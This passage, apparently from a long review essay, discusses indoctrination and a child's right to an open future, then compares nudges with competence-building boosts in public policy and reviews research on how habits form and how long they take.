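The step from practice to pleasure is open to doubt. Plenty of children share their toys for years without enjoying it. Aristotle writes that most people refrain from wrongdoing through fear of punishment, and he concedes that brave acts are often painful. Children may learn through shame and regret much of what Burnyeat says they learn through enjoyment, and a parent who relies on those feelings is using a harsher method. More seriously, the same process would work for a bad upbringing. A boy whose family teaches him to humiliate servants, and who comes to enjoy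 it, will also feel that he has seen for himself how servants ought to be treated. Burnyeat shows how a child can come to understand a good starting point but leaves unclear how she would discover that hers was bad.

*On R. S. Peters' "Reason and Habit"* (2021) argues that the puzzle depends on Kant's distinction between autonomy and heteronomy, which is following a rule that comes from outside oneself. Aristotle made no such distinction. His aim was a happy life, and by Kant's standard all of his ethics would be heteronomous, so Peters may have been asking him for something he never offered. Without Kant's distinction, the puzzle disappears for a parent who wants only to raise a good person, but it remains for one who also wants her daughter to be able to reject the family's idea of goodness.

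### Teaching children to reason

Such a parent might try to teach her daughter only how to reason, leaving the values for later. Macmillan (1983), in *On Certainty and Indoctrination*, argued that the same problem arises there. Schools in a democracy want pupils to base their beliefs on reasons and revise them when given better ones. To do this, pupils must first trust rational methods. But if a pupil demanded an argument for trusting arguments, she would have no reason to accept any she was given. It seems, then, that she must hold this belief beyond challenge, even though the school wants her beliefs to be open to challenge. Macmillan concludes that students "must be indoctrinated in order not to be indoctrinated" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Thinking*, 2025).

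One response is that much of what children learn at this level isn't a belief they could hold for reasons. Ariso (2018), in *Teaching Children to Ignore Alternatives is—Sometimes—Necessary*, draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's notion of a certainty, something people have to take for granted to think or speak at all. A child who learns to count just goes on from three to four, without concluding from evidence that four comes next, and her teacher has to discourage the alternatives before counting can begin. Ariso therefore thinks the word "indoctrination" is dispensable here.

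Defenders of religious schooling have used a similar idea. Lang reports Ronald Laura and Michael Leahy's argument that every system of belief rests on primitive assumptions that resist falsification. They say that if relying on such assumptions doesn't make science irrational, it doesn't make faith irrational either.

One can tell the cases apart by asking whether what the child learned stays open to later reasons. Green took roughly this view. He would permit teaching a belief without argument, as when a toddler is taught about hot stoves, only if reasons could later support it. The proposal is a good reply to Macmillan. A girl who has learned to check claims against evidence can check her textbook, and even what her teacher told her about checking claims. She can't doubt all her methods at once, but she can use some of them to correct the others. A creed that treats doubt as a sin gives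 her no way to do this. Laura and Leahy may be right that every system has unargued starting points, but some starting points permit much more revision than others.

It does less well with feelings. The man in Wilson's example revised his belief but still felt the disgust. Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, makes the same observation about racial prejudice, which can keep affecting a person's preferences long after she has given up the racist beliefs her parents taught her. So a lesson can leave someone's opinions open to reasons but not her emotional reactions, and parents who want to avoid this have to watch what they make a child afraid or ashamed of as well as what they tell her.

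Openness is also hard to observe. A pupil who has a rebuttal for every standard objection looks more open than a classmate who blushes and changes the subject, but she may have been taught those rebuttals. A better check would be to give her strong and weak objections that nobody has prepared her for, and see whether the strong ones trouble her more.

Others think openness relies too much on human reason. Harvey Siegel, a philosopher of education, compared the indoctrinated person to someone in a straitjacket who is too sedated to notice it. Dahlbeck replies that everyone who lives among other people is already in a straitjacket, since other people's ideas both restrict ours and make ours possible. Following Spinoza, he argues that reason alone is too weak to protect a community from hatred and jealousy, so education needs shared emotional attachments and some indoctrination to create them.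 He may be right about the attachments, but they vary in how much criticism they allow. For example, a school can teach students to love their country without making it unthinkable to march against its wars.

### The open future

In 1980, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to state what adults owe to the person a child will become. He wrote that some rights, such as the right to choose a religion, belong to adults because they can make their own decisions. A child can't exercise these rights yet, but adults can violate them in advance, so others must hold them in trust for her. In his example, cutting off the legs of a two-month-old who can't yet walk would violate her later right to walk down the pavement. Feinberg called these rights-in-trust, taken together, the child's *right to an open future*.

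Feinberg tested his idea of a child's right to an open future on *Wisconsin v. Yoder*, in which the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. He wrote that education should send a child into the world with "as many open opportunities as possible", and that a child trained only to farm would struggle to become an engineer or a doctor. Yet he thought the decision was not mistaken, because two more years of school made little difference to the children and perhaps a crucial one to the survival of the Amish. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, finds this inconsistent, because a teenager who leaves at fourteen may never go back, in which case the two years are decisive. Bandman would replace Feinberg's right with a right to develop, which includes care and enlightenment as well as freedom from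 interference.

Millum argues that if the right covers every option that an adult would be free to choose, it condemns harmless decisions. He imagines a sect that admits only people who were baptized as infants. Graeme turns down a free baptism for his six-month-old daughter, which permanently closes that sect to her, but he hardly seems to have violated her rights. If the right covers only a reasonable range of options, it is more plausible, but then some other principle, not the right itself, has to determine which options matter. If it covers only the development of her capacity to choose, almost nobody disagrees with it. The example of the legs makes the strong version look better than it is, because amputation destroys a capacity and violates the infant's existing right to an intact body, whereas Graeme only removed an option.

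In *No right to an open future* (2025), Millum argues that an adult has no right that other people refrain from shaping her preferences. A friend may put her off whisky by explaining the link between heavy drinking and cancer, though he may not hypnotise her without her consent. Parents therefore can't violate such a right in advance merely by influencing what their child will want. If they brainwash her, they wrong her by damaging her ability to think. Millum concludes that there is no compelling argument for a distinctive right to an open future, and that its justified demands rest on the child's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights.

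Dietrich (2022), in *Critical Reflection and the Limits of Parental Authority*, gets more definite guidance by focusing on what a child needs to reconsider her life later. Religious parents may teach her that divorce is a grave sin, but not that women have no legal right to end a marriage. They may teach creationism, but they may not misrepresent evolution or keep her from learning about it. In both cases, the parents may press a conviction on her as long as they leave her the means to find out that others reject it and why.

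Whether a state should enforce such limits is a separate question. In *Compulsory Autonomy-Promoting Education*, Schinkel (2010) reviewed the liberal arguments for requiring every school to promote autonomy and found none strong enough to justify compulsion. Some depend on evidence that nobody has collected, and others appeal to an ideal of the good life that many of the families don't share.

### Parents and their convictions

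Dietrich assumes that parents may try to pass on their convictions. Matthew Clayton disagrees, and Hohl (2025) sets out and answers his argument in *Is It Morally Permissible for Parents to Attempt to Convince Their Children*. The dispute is about matters on which reasonable people differ, such as religion or eating meat, not basic morality, which everyone agrees children must learn. Clayton compares a child to a patient in a coma. A surgeon may not give the patient a nose job just because he is sure she would look better. He has to wait until she wakes up and can decide. Clayton argues that parents should likewise leave contested questions until their children can judge them.

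Clayton's rule is mainly about motives. A parent who serves meat to give his child a balanced diet respects the child's independence, but one who serves the same meal to make the child a meat-eater does not. Parents may even choose a religious school if their reason is that it is nearby. Adam Swift is somewhat more permissive. He would let parents share their beliefs as far as a close relationship with their children requires it, but still not because they think the beliefs are true.

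Hohl replies that children, unlike people who are asleep, take part in forming their values, often asking "why" from the age of two or three. They form these values during the years when Clayton would have their parents wait. She distinguishes trying to influence a child from trying to control the result. A vegan mother may explain her reasons, tell stories that support them and hope that her son agrees. She must also encourage his questions and describe other views truthfully and respectfully. She must not punish him for disagreeing or make him pretend to agree.

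Hohl makes concessions to two objections to this view. The first is that families influence children through habit as well as argument, so a child who prays before every dinner may become a Christian without realizing it. Hohl agrees and says that such conditioning is wrong, although a family may celebrate Christmas without trying to make anyone believe. The second is that a small child depends on her parents so heavily that even gentle persuasion may determine what she believes. Hohl therefore adds a duty to let other adults influence her, including some who disagree with the parents. Under this duty, atheist parents must let a Christian friend argue for Christianity, and may then argue back.

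Hohl's argument is stronger than Clayton's. Clayton's rule would require the vegan mother to plan meals as if she had no view about killing animals, which is hard to do and impossible for anyone else to check. Hohl's conditions are easier to check, because an outsider can see whether she punishes her son for eating a sausage at a party. But they suit a child of six better than a child of two. By the time the boy can discuss meat with his mother, he may already find it revolting, and Wareham's argument about feelings applies to him as much as to a child with a religious upbringing. So much depends on the other adults, who can show him that people he likes live differently.

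### The classroom wall

Parents can send a child to spend time with friends who disagree with them, but all the students at a school see the same walls. In "The Limits of 'Indoctrination' Talk" (Blog of the APA, January 2026), the political philosopher Sonia Maria Pavel argued that calling something indoctrination does little to settle disputes about what belongs on those walls. A teacher who hangs the national flag may face a complaint about nationalism, and adding other countries' flags may bring worse complaints. An Idaho teacher received a reprimand for a sign reading "Everyone is welcome here" above raised hands of different skin tones. Leaving the walls bare would also influence the children, though in a different direction.

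Pavel thinks philosophers' definitions don't help much with such cases. It is unclear what it would mean for second graders to be suitably open-minded about a flag, since the school is still trying to develop their open-mindedness. She doubts that adults meet the standard either. Her first course in political philosophy set the direction of her life, and she suspects that being impressed by Socrates had more to do with it than any argument for the examined life. If every unreasoned influence is indoctrination, then so is learning English. She concludes that people who fight over the word "indoctrination" are avoiding their actual disagreement, which is about what schools should teach and whether that should include patriotism.

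She is right that no definition of indoctrination will tell a school whether to hang a flag. But she concludes too quickly that, because some unreasoned influence is unavoidable, it is a mistake to try to draw the line at all. Schools can influence children without giving reasons and still differ in how they respond when a child asks for them. Before a school adopts a morning pledge, for example, it has to defend patriotism on its merits, and Pavel's argument applies in full to that decision. Once it has a pledge, it also has to decide what happens to a girl who stays in her seat and says she doesn't believe the words. If the teacher makes her stand and recite them anyway, the school is demanding the outward show of allegiance that Hohl says parents must not demand.

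## Nudging choices and boosting competence

Governments that want adults to save more or eat better often prefer influence that people can refuse, and many have taken their methods from behavioural science. In 2008 Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the *nudge*, a change in how options are presented that steers people without removing any option or significantly changing their incentives. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food is not, because it removes an option.

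In 2017 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff contrasted nudges with *boosts*, interventions that improve a person's competence to make her own choices. Their *Nudging and Boosting Financial Decisions* (2019) restates the contrast along seven dimensions. It compares the clearest cases of each: nudges that don't try to inform anyone, such as automatic enrolment, and boosts meant to last.

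| | Nudge | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| **Target** | What people do | What people are able to do |
| **Research behind it** | Studies of predictable errors and weak self-control | Studies of what people do well within their limits, and how they improve |
| **Causal route** | A changed setting turns a weakness toward a chosen outcome | New skills, knowledge or tools, or a setting that makes existing skills easier to use |
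| **View of the mind** | A fast automatic system that slow deliberation seldom corrects | Processes that training can change |
| **After it stops** | Behaviour goes back to what it was | The effect should last |
| **Ambition** | Repair one costly mistake in one setting | Prepare people for many decisions |
| **Ethics** | May escape notice or limit autonomy | Needs cooperation, so people can decline |

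Reminders, warnings and nutrition labels fall between nudges and boosts. Sunstein calls them educative nudges, and Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff accept that these largely overlap with short-term boosts, which help with one problem on one occasion.

### The causal route

The retirement plan Save More Tomorrow shows how a nudge can work by relying on people's weaknesses, without correcting them or teaching anything. People tend to favour money now over money later, but less strongly when both are in the future. So the plan asks employees to commit part of their next pay rises to savings. Because the deductions start when pay goes up, take-home pay may never visibly fall, and employees don't feel a loss. After that, inertia keeps most of them enrolled.

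A boost with the same purpose could teach employees the rule of 72: money growing at x per cent a year doubles in about 72/x years. At 6 per cent, savings double in about twelve years, which shows employees how much they lose by delaying for a decade. Unlike Save More Tomorrow, the rule also helps them with debt, since they can work out that a debt at 18 per cent would double in about four years.

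Grüne-Yanoff, Marchionni and Feufel (2018), in *Toward a Framework for Selecting Behavioural Policies*, express the difference between nudging and boosting in two simple models, where B is behaviour, E is the environment, and R is a person's repertoire of rules of thumb. The nudge model is B = h(E). A given environment reliably triggers a given rule, so a policymaker changes behaviour by changing E. The boost model is B = h(R, E). The person chooses a rule that suits the environment, so a policymaker can change behaviour by adding to R. They leave open the possibility that the two models fit different rules of thumb.

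The dispute over whether people can learn better rules is partly about experimental methods. Herzog and Hertwig (2024) report in *Boosting* that psychologists in the 1950s and 1960s often gave participants repeated trials and feedback, and concluded that people were fairly good intuitive statisticians. The later research behind nudging mostly used written scenarios with no chance to practise, so poor first answers in those studies don't show that practice would fail.

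### What remains when the intervention stops

Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's practical test for telling a nudge from a boost is to remove the intervention and keep everything else the same. If behaviour returns to its earlier state, the intervention was probably a nudge; if the change persists, it was more likely a boost. For example, if a cafeteria nudges customers towards fruit by placing it next to the till, they should return to crisps when the fruit is moved back.

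They make one exception. A nudge that people meet every day may leave a routine that outlasts it, and in that case, they say, the nudge has turned into a boost. Here their test no longer separates building a capacity from installing a preference or habit, because a lasting effect need not be a skill. A customer who has taken fruit at the till for a year, and now reaches for it without thinking, may be no better at deciding what to eat. If she starts training for a marathon and needs a high-calorie lunch, her routine will lead her to the wrong choice.

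The test can also miss a successful boost. A patient who comes to understand a treatment may make the same decision she would have made without that understanding. Herzog and Hertwig recommend that trials measure competence as well as behaviour, which would help with both problems. Such a trial would give the fruit eater an unfamiliar menu and a changed goal, and check whether her choices adapt.

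### One more case in 7,000

In 1995 the UK's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that a new type of contraceptive pill doubled the risk of thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot. Many women stopped taking the pill, and Herzog and Hertwig cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. One can describe that change in two ways:

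- relative increase: (2 − 1) / 1 = 100 per cent
- absolute increase: 2/7,000 − 1/7,000 = 1/7,000, or about 0.014 percentage points

Both figures are correct, but the relative one would be the same if the risk had gone from 1 in 7 to 2 in 7, so a woman can't tell from it whether to worry. If the committee had published the absolute numbers, it would have given her a short-term boost for this decision. If she has learned to ask "out of how many?", she can also question the next warning, whoever writes it.

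A leaflet designed to produce one choice works differently, because even if every sentence in it is true, it leaves a patient no better at judging his next test result. Hertwig and Ryall (2019), in *Nudge versus Boost*, imagine a policymaker who gives a patient "slick brochures" on the weakness of natural remedies to get him to accept conventional treatment, or dwells on the pain of treatment and what his family would go through to get him to refuse it.

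Breast screening is a harder case because the people who want women to choose it have good reasons. Bovens (2025), in *The ethics of boost*, discusses an infographic about 200 women. Screening reduces the number who die of breast cancer from four to three, but it also leads three women to be treated for a cancer that would never have threatened their lives. A leaflet writer who wanted more women to attend could say only that screening cuts deaths from breast cancer by a quarter.

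Britain's National Health Service declined to publish the infographic, although its pamphlet states in words that for every 200 women screened, one life is saved and three women are treated unnecessarily. Bovens suspects that the infographic's fuller account might have put women off screening. He argues that public health bodies have to balance women's understanding against saving lives, and that they may be right to explain somewhat less if fewer women die as a result.

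That is a real conflict, since the national benefit, according to the pamphlet, is 1,300 lives a year. But the extra lives saved by explaining less would be those of women who would have said no if they had understood more. A health service that leaves out a fact because of the decision it might lead to is steering those women, and it needs to defend the omission as steering. Bovens also does not show that the infographic would have lowered attendance.

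### Evidence that boosts work

The best-known long-term boost teaches people to interpret probabilities. Suppose 10 per cent of a clinic's patients have sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Of those who have it, 80 per cent show certain symptoms; of those who don't, 10 per cent show them too. How likely is sepsis in a patient with the symptoms? The standard formula, Bayes' theorem, gives:

P(sepsis | symptoms) = (0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 47%

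Most people find it hard to work out the chance that a patient with symptoms has sepsis, so the training has them imagine 100 patients. Ten have sepsis, and eight of those have symptoms. Nine of the other 90 also have symptoms, so 8 of the 17 patients with symptoms have sepsis.

Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer taught this translation with a computer tutorial in under two hours. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff report that performance had not dropped fifteen weeks later. *Moving from nudging to boosting* (Hertwig, Michie and colleagues, 2025) reports that teaching Bayes' rule directly had smaller and shorter-lived effects. Giving people a problem already stated in whole numbers also improves their answers, but it isn't meant to improve their reasoning about problems in any other form.

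In a second trial, Alejandro Drexler and colleagues compared two kinds of training for owners of very small businesses in the Dominican Republic. Some owners received standard accounting lessons. Others learned a rule: keep business and household money in two drawers, and move money between them only with a written IOU. Owners who learned the rule became more likely to keep records, calculate monthly revenue and separate their accounts. The standard lessons covered more but produced no significant change. The rule most helped owners with weaker skills or poorer financial practices.

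People can also understand a risk without acting on it. In a randomised trial, Odette Wegwarth and colleagues showed patients with chronic pain the harms of opioids in either a fact box (a short table of benefits and harms) or an interactive simulation of patients' experiences over time. Both formats improved patients' understanding of the risks, but nine months later, those who had used the simulation were more likely than those who had seen the fact box to have reduced or stopped their opioid use and to have taken up other therapies.

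An investment experiment shows why it matters to measure understanding separately from behavior. German undergraduates divided money between a safe fund and a risky one. Some read a description of the expected returns, while others drew possible outcomes one at a time and watched the distribution build up. The second group put more money into the risky fund and gave more accurate answers about its expected return and the chance of a loss. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff welcome the greater appetite for risk, since many Germans distrust shares. But a bank would welcome it too, and a good sales pitch could also produce it, so the accuracy scores are needed to show that the tool improved understanding.

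There is less evidence for boosting than the number of examples suggests. Herzog and Hertwig, who advocate boosting, say that very few studies have followed people for long and few have tested boosts outside the laboratory. Doctors who master a simple decision rule in a study may not use it on the ward. Even positive results can be mixed. Herzog and Hertwig cite a trial in which lengthening family meals by about ten minutes improved children's diets, but Bovens noticed that the children in that trial ate as much dessert and cold meat as before and drank more sugary drinks.

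Herzog and Hertwig cite a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, that found no evidence that nudges worked after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The evidence for defaults is stronger. Defaults also require less of people than boosts, which work only if people have enough ability and interest to learn. A policy built only on boosts could therefore fail to help those who most need it. The shopkeepers' trial suggests that a sufficiently simple boost can avoid this problem.

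### Nudging oneself

Some people nudge themselves. Someone who keeps eating chocolate can put it on a high shelf, and someone who scrolls too much can turn off notifications. Herzog and Hertwig call this *self-nudging* and count it as a boost, because the person learns how her surroundings affect her and rearranges them for her own ends.

The phone app one sec automates the idea. A user lists the apps she wants to open less, and whenever she taps one, she has to wait a few seconds and then decide whether she still wants to open it. After six weeks, users opened those apps 57 per cent less often and were more satisfied with their use of social media.

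Self-nudging is a mixed case. The pause works like any other nudge, by making an impulse slightly harder to follow, but it is also a boost because she chose it, understands it and can remove it. The 57 per cent figure doesn't show what would happen if she deleted one sec. Her scrolling might return at once, but she would still know how to put an obstacle in her own way. Someone who installed the app on a friend's advice and never thought about why it worked might go back to scrolling without having learned how to do that.

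Bovens asks why choosing to nudge oneself should count as a gain in capacity when choosing to be nudged by others does not. He could ask his wife to serve healthier meals, or pick an employer whose canteen serves them. Citizens could elect a government that nudges them. In each case people use their weaknesses to reach goals they have set for themselves.

Bovens's examples show that a person can fully approve of a nudge, but not that it makes her more capable. If his wife stops planning the meals, he may know no more about feeding himself than before. A voter also has much less control over a national default than a husband has over dinner. Giving permission means that a person accepts the influence, which is a matter of her meta-preferences, but she may still be unable to manage without it. The same policy can also boost one person and nudge another. Teaching a parent to plan longer meals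 gives the parent a skill, while the children just find more fruit in front of them.

### Does the label settle anything?

In *Nudge versus Boost*, Sims and Müller (2018) argue that we can't tell whether a policy is permissible by classifying it as a nudge or a boost. They consider distinguishing the two by typical examples and by causal mechanism, and conclude that neither method establishes the needed moral difference without circular reasoning.

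If respect for autonomy is part of the definition of a boost, the claim that boosts respect autonomy is circular, because nobody will call an intervention a boost until they have judged it respectful. A definition that mentions only a mechanism, such as adding to a person's repertoire, avoids the circle but leaves open whether boosts respect autonomy. A government could expand adults' repertoires by forcing them to attend classes in probability. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff concede that putting boosts into a compulsory curriculum would curtail pupils' autonomy.

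*Boosts vs. Nudges from a Welfarist Perspective* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2018) argues that nudges and boosts must both respect people's own considered view of what is good for them, but that they need different justifications because they change behaviour in different ways. The designers of a nudge such as the Save More Tomorrow plan have to know that employees really want to save more, since the plan will influence them whether they do or not. Someone teaching a boost such as the rule of 72 needs to know much less about her pupils' goals, because a pupil who would rather spend the money can use the rule to see how much she would give up by not saving it.

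This makes boosts easier to justify but doesn't make every boost permissible, so it doesn't refute Sims and Müller. Mapping Ignorance's *Is boost the new nudge?* reports that they advise judging policies case by case, defending a particular theory of autonomy, and looking at the social setting. The choice of theory matters because the compulsory probability class would be viewed favourably under a theory based on skills, while under one based on approval the judgement would depend on whether the adults wanted to be there. Bovens reaches a similar conclusion, and adds that labels such as "nudge" and "boost" are more useful for academic marketing than for moral analysis. The distinction is still useful for predicting what people will be able to do once a policy ends.

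### Why a policymaker might withhold a free boost

A policymaker might choose not to boost people even if boosting were free. Hertwig and Ryall show this with a model of a policymaker and a decision maker. In each round, the decision maker picks one of two actions. One is better for her, but the policymaker may prefer the other. She relies on a cue from her surroundings but misinterprets it. The policymaker can leave her alone, nudge her by changing the cue, or boost her, which immediately and permanently removes her bias.

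In one example, a diner takes her cue from the type of cafeteria she walks into. She needs a light meal on 80 per cent of days. She thinks she is good at picking the cafeteria that suits her needs, so she eats whatever it encourages, but she chooses correctly on only 60 per cent of days. A well-meaning policymaker can raise that to 80 per cent by giving every cafeteria a healthy layout. A boost would also raise it to 80 per cent, because she would realise that a light meal is more likely to be right whichever cafeteria she enters. If the policymaker's interests match hers, she does equally well with either.

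The model can also have repeated rounds, in which interests sometimes conflict. After a nudge, the policymaker can still nudge or boost in the next round, but a boost ends nudging for good. In a simplified version, the policymaker gains 1 point whenever the person does what it wants and loses 1 whenever she doesn't, and their interests agree in a share *p* of rounds. Without a nudge or boost, her bias leads her to act against the policymaker's wishes every time.

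- If it always nudges, it gets its way every round and averages 1 point.
- Once it has boosted her, it gets its way only when they agree, and averages *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1.

If they agree nine times in ten, those averages are 1 and 0.8. Nudging has the higher average for any *p* below 1, so the policymaker never boosts, even in a round where both would be equally happy with a boost. Hertwig and Ryall prove the general result for cases where nudges always work and interests sometimes conflict. The power to nudge later has what economists call option value.

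The result changes if nudges fail in the situations where the two agree. A boost is then the only way to get the outcome both want. The policymaker will boost if agreement is common enough, or if it cares enough about the present round. Hertwig and Ryall draw the odd implication that a politician who thinks only of the next election may boost more readily than a patient one, because someone else will have to deal with the boosted voters.

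Accountability helps only in some cases. In another version, the policymaker serves three rounds and earns a bonus if the decision maker's results have not been bad overall. The policymaker always nudges in the first round and boosts later only if poor results have put the bonus in doubt, the bonus is large enough, and there is still time to earn it. This means a decision maker who happens to do well despite the nudges never gets the boost.

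The model makes strong assumptions. The decision maker never learns from experience, though real people often do, and no rival to the policymaker offers to teach her. Hertwig and Ryall raise the possibility of private firms selling boosts but don't work out what would follow. On the other hand, real boosts cost money, which gives a policymaker one more reason not to provide them. A policymaker also need not be selfish to withhold boosts. It may sincerely believe that a patient who prefers natural remedies is wrong about his own good.

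The argument applies to any provider, government or not, that gains from a weakness it could help the user overcome. The company behind a running app and its user both want her to run on most days, but on a day when she ought to rest, the company may still want her to open the app. Explaining how the streak counter influences her would take the company little effort, but she might then stop opening the app on rest days. If the company tests several versions of the app and keeps whichever brings users back most often, it may drop the explanation without anyone having reasoned this out.

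## How habits form and when they serve the person

Some habits form by accident, like the cafeteria customer's routine of taking fruit at the till. People also build habits deliberately, so that they will floss or go running even when they don't feel like it. The same learning process produces both kinds.

### Cue, response and reward

Most everyday habits begin with a goal. *Psychology of Habit* (Wood and Rünger, 2016) uses the example of someone who wants coffee in the morning. The filter she takes out is a stable cue, measuring the grounds is the response, and the coffee is the reward. Each repetition slightly strengthens the link in memory between the cue and the response. When the reward is better than expected, the brain releases a burst of dopamine, which strengthens the link further. The bursts weaken as the reward becomes predictable, but by then the sight of the filter can bring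 the next step to mind without any thought of coffee.

People rarely set out to learn these links. In one study that Wood and Rünger cite, participants recorded hourly what they were doing, and about 43% of their actions were things they did almost every day, usually in the same setting.

A habit differs from other well-practised behaviour in that the response continues when the person no longer wants the reward. Tricomi and colleagues trained people to respond to pictures for snacks, then let them eat one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. Participants with extensive training kept making the response that earned that snack. In another experiment, people who habitually ate popcorn at the cinema ate more of it there than people with a weak habit, even when it was stale and they disliked it. People with equally strong habits acted on their dislike when they watched music videos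 in a campus meeting room instead, and ate little of the stale popcorn.

Researchers often model this with two ways of choosing. A planner works out what each action would lead to now. A habit-like learner instead stores a value for each action in each situation, and changes it only through experience:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the learner updates. Suppose α is 0.1 and the learner's stored value for cinema popcorn is 10 points of pleasure, based on past experience. A stale mouthful worth 0 lowers the stored value only to 9, so eating still looks attractive. A planner who knew the popcorn was stale would value it at 0 immediately.

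The model may not describe how habits work, although it fits the cinema result well. Wood and Rünger report studies in which people's reliance on stored values did not predict whether they formed habits. The people who kept responding for unwanted rewards were those who did little planning. Rats that had to choose between two actions with different rewards did not form habits even after long training, and they stopped working for a food once experimenters had paired it with a toxin. Weighing options seems to protect against habit, even when the behaviour is frequent.

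Laboratory evidence for habits is also less reliable than the classic experiments suggest. Although habits are everywhere in daily life, Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) call them "extremely hard to elicit in the lab" in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*.

### How long a habit takes

*How are habits formed* (Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues, 2010) followed 96 volunteers, mostly postgraduate students, as they tried to form a habit. Each chose something healthy to do once a day, tied to a regular event, such as drinking a bottle of water with lunch or running for 15 minutes before dinner. For 84 days, the researchers asked them to report whether they had done it and rate how automatic it felt on a scale from 0 to 42. Volunteers were paid £30 for taking part, whether or not they succeeded.

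They fitted a curve to each person's scores:

y = a − b·e^(−cx)

In this equation, y is automaticity on day x, a is the plateau, b is the distance from the starting score to the plateau, and c is the speed of the climb. The median values were a = 35, b = 30 and c = 0.042. Someone with those values would start at 5 and reach about 15 after ten days, but would gain only about one point between days 56 and 66, so early repetitions add more automaticity than later ones.

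The median time to reach 95% of the plateau was 66 days, which many books and apps now give as the time it takes to form a habit. The figure comes from only 39 of the 82 people who supplied enough data, because the curve did not fit the others well. Individual times ranged from 18 to 254 days, but the study lasted 84 days, so any longer time is a projection. Exercise took a median of 91 days, compared with 59 for drinking and 65 for eating, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. All the volunteers wanted to form a habit, but about half did not repeat the behaviour consistently enough to do so.

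Missing a single day hardly affected the habit. Automaticity fell by an average of 0.29 points the next day and recovered once the person resumed. When an app resets a streak to zero after one missed day, the person therefore loses far more of the streak than of the habit.

de Wit, Bieleke and colleagues, in *The Shape of Habits*, describe a repeat of the study designed for 800 people in four countries, and point out weaknesses in the original analysis. It allowed plateaus of up to 49 on a scale that stops at 42, and it did not test an S-shaped curve, in which habits grow slowly at first. Later tracking studies do agree with the original that growth slows towards a ceiling and that people differ widely, according to *The temporal trajectories of habit decay in daily life*.

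*Time to Form a Habit* (Singh, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 20 studies of health habits, only four of which had timed how long the habits took to form. The medians were 59 and 66 days, and the averages ranged from 91 to 154 days, with the highest for evening stretching. Individual times ranged from 4 to 335 days. In the study with the 59-day median, only 23% of participants reached the threshold for having a habit, so the median covers only that minority. The review refutes the popular claim that 21 days is enough to form a habit, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate to replace it.

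Larger data sets suggest that the time a habit takes to form depends heavily on the behaviour. *What can machine learning teach us about habit formation* (2023) analysed more than 12 million observations of gym attendance and 40 million of handwashing in hospitals. It counted a habit as formed once a person's behaviour had become about as predictable from its context as it would get. The gym habit took about six months on average and handwashing a few weeks, according to the Chen Institute's *No Magic Number for Time It Takes to Form Habits*. One of the researchers acknowledges in Caltech's *No magic number for time it takes to form habits* that some of the hospital workers may have had the habit before they began wearing the badges that recorded it.

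These data don't rely on people's reports of how automatic a behaviour feels, but they measure how predictable it is, which is slightly different from how automatic it is. A woman who goes to the gym every Monday for her favourite class is highly predictable, but she may still decide each week to go. The more predictable gymgoers responded less to a programme that encouraged extra visits, as one would expect if habit had made them less sensitive to rewards. They may also have responded less because they were already going as often as they wanted to.

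### Installing a habit in oneself

People can use habits to govern themselves, by arranging in advance what they will do when they are tired or distracted. The habit then runs without a fresh decision. A runner who keeps hitting snooze could make a habit of putting on her shoes after coffee, to help her do what she has already decided to do. Wood and Neal (2007), in *A new look at habits and the habit-goal interface*, describe how goals can direct habits by motivating the repetition that forms them and by leading people to the cues that trigger them. Another study found that on days when people's intention to exercise was weaker than usual, they exercised only to the extent that it was already a habit.

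The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer studied a simple way to start a habit, called an *implementation intention*. This is a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y", such as "if I have finished my coffee, I will put on my running shoes". With an ordinary goal, such as running more, the runner has to notice an opportunity and decide what to do with it. The if-then plan sets the occasion and the action in advance, so that finishing the coffee prompts the runner to put on the shoes.

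Sheina Orbell and colleagues tested this in 1997 with women asked to examine their own breasts for lumps. Among those who strongly intended to do the exam in the next month, all who had written down when and where they would do it reported following through, compared with 53% of those who had not. In 2006 Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran pooled 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations on reaching goals. That is a large effect for a sentence or two of planning, though many of the tests were short and relied on self-reports.

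Wood and Rünger note that implementation intentions influence behaviour mainly when they agree with what the person wants. Suppose a runner plans to put on her running shoes after coffee. If she soon decides that she would rather swim, she will probably stop putting them on. After months of repetition, the plan may have become a habit, and she may put them on anyway. She can therefore use the early weeks to find out whether she likes the routine while it is still easy to abandon.

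Like self-nudging, installing a habit in oneself this way uses a capacity, because the runner has to know which moments in her day are reliable enough to serve as cues.

### What remains when payments stop

Paying people is another way to get them through the early repetitions. If a month of payments could establish years of exercise, the payments would be a bargain for employers and health services.

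Charness and Gneezy (2009), in *Incentives to Exercise*, paid people to visit a gym several times in one month and tracked them after the payments ended. Their attendance rose markedly compared with control groups. The whole gain came from people who had not been regular gymgoers. In the second of two studies, weight, waist size and pulse rate also improved, which suggests participants had not simply replaced other exercise with gym visits.

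Dan Acland and Matthew Levy ran a similar experiment with students, published in 2015 as *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*. They also found that attendance increased after the payments ended, but much of the increase had disappeared after the winter break. The students had misjudged their future willpower, greatly overestimating how often they would go, and they seem not to have foreseen that the paid visits would make later visits more likely.

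Another trial offered 836 new gym members a gift card worth $30 or $60 for nine visits in six weeks, while a control group received $30 whether or not they went. According to Quartz's *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym*, members had expected to go three times a week, but they averaged two visits in the first week and only one a week after eight weeks. The payments made no significant difference to attendance, even while they were on offer, so the trial cannot show whether extra visits would have become a habit.

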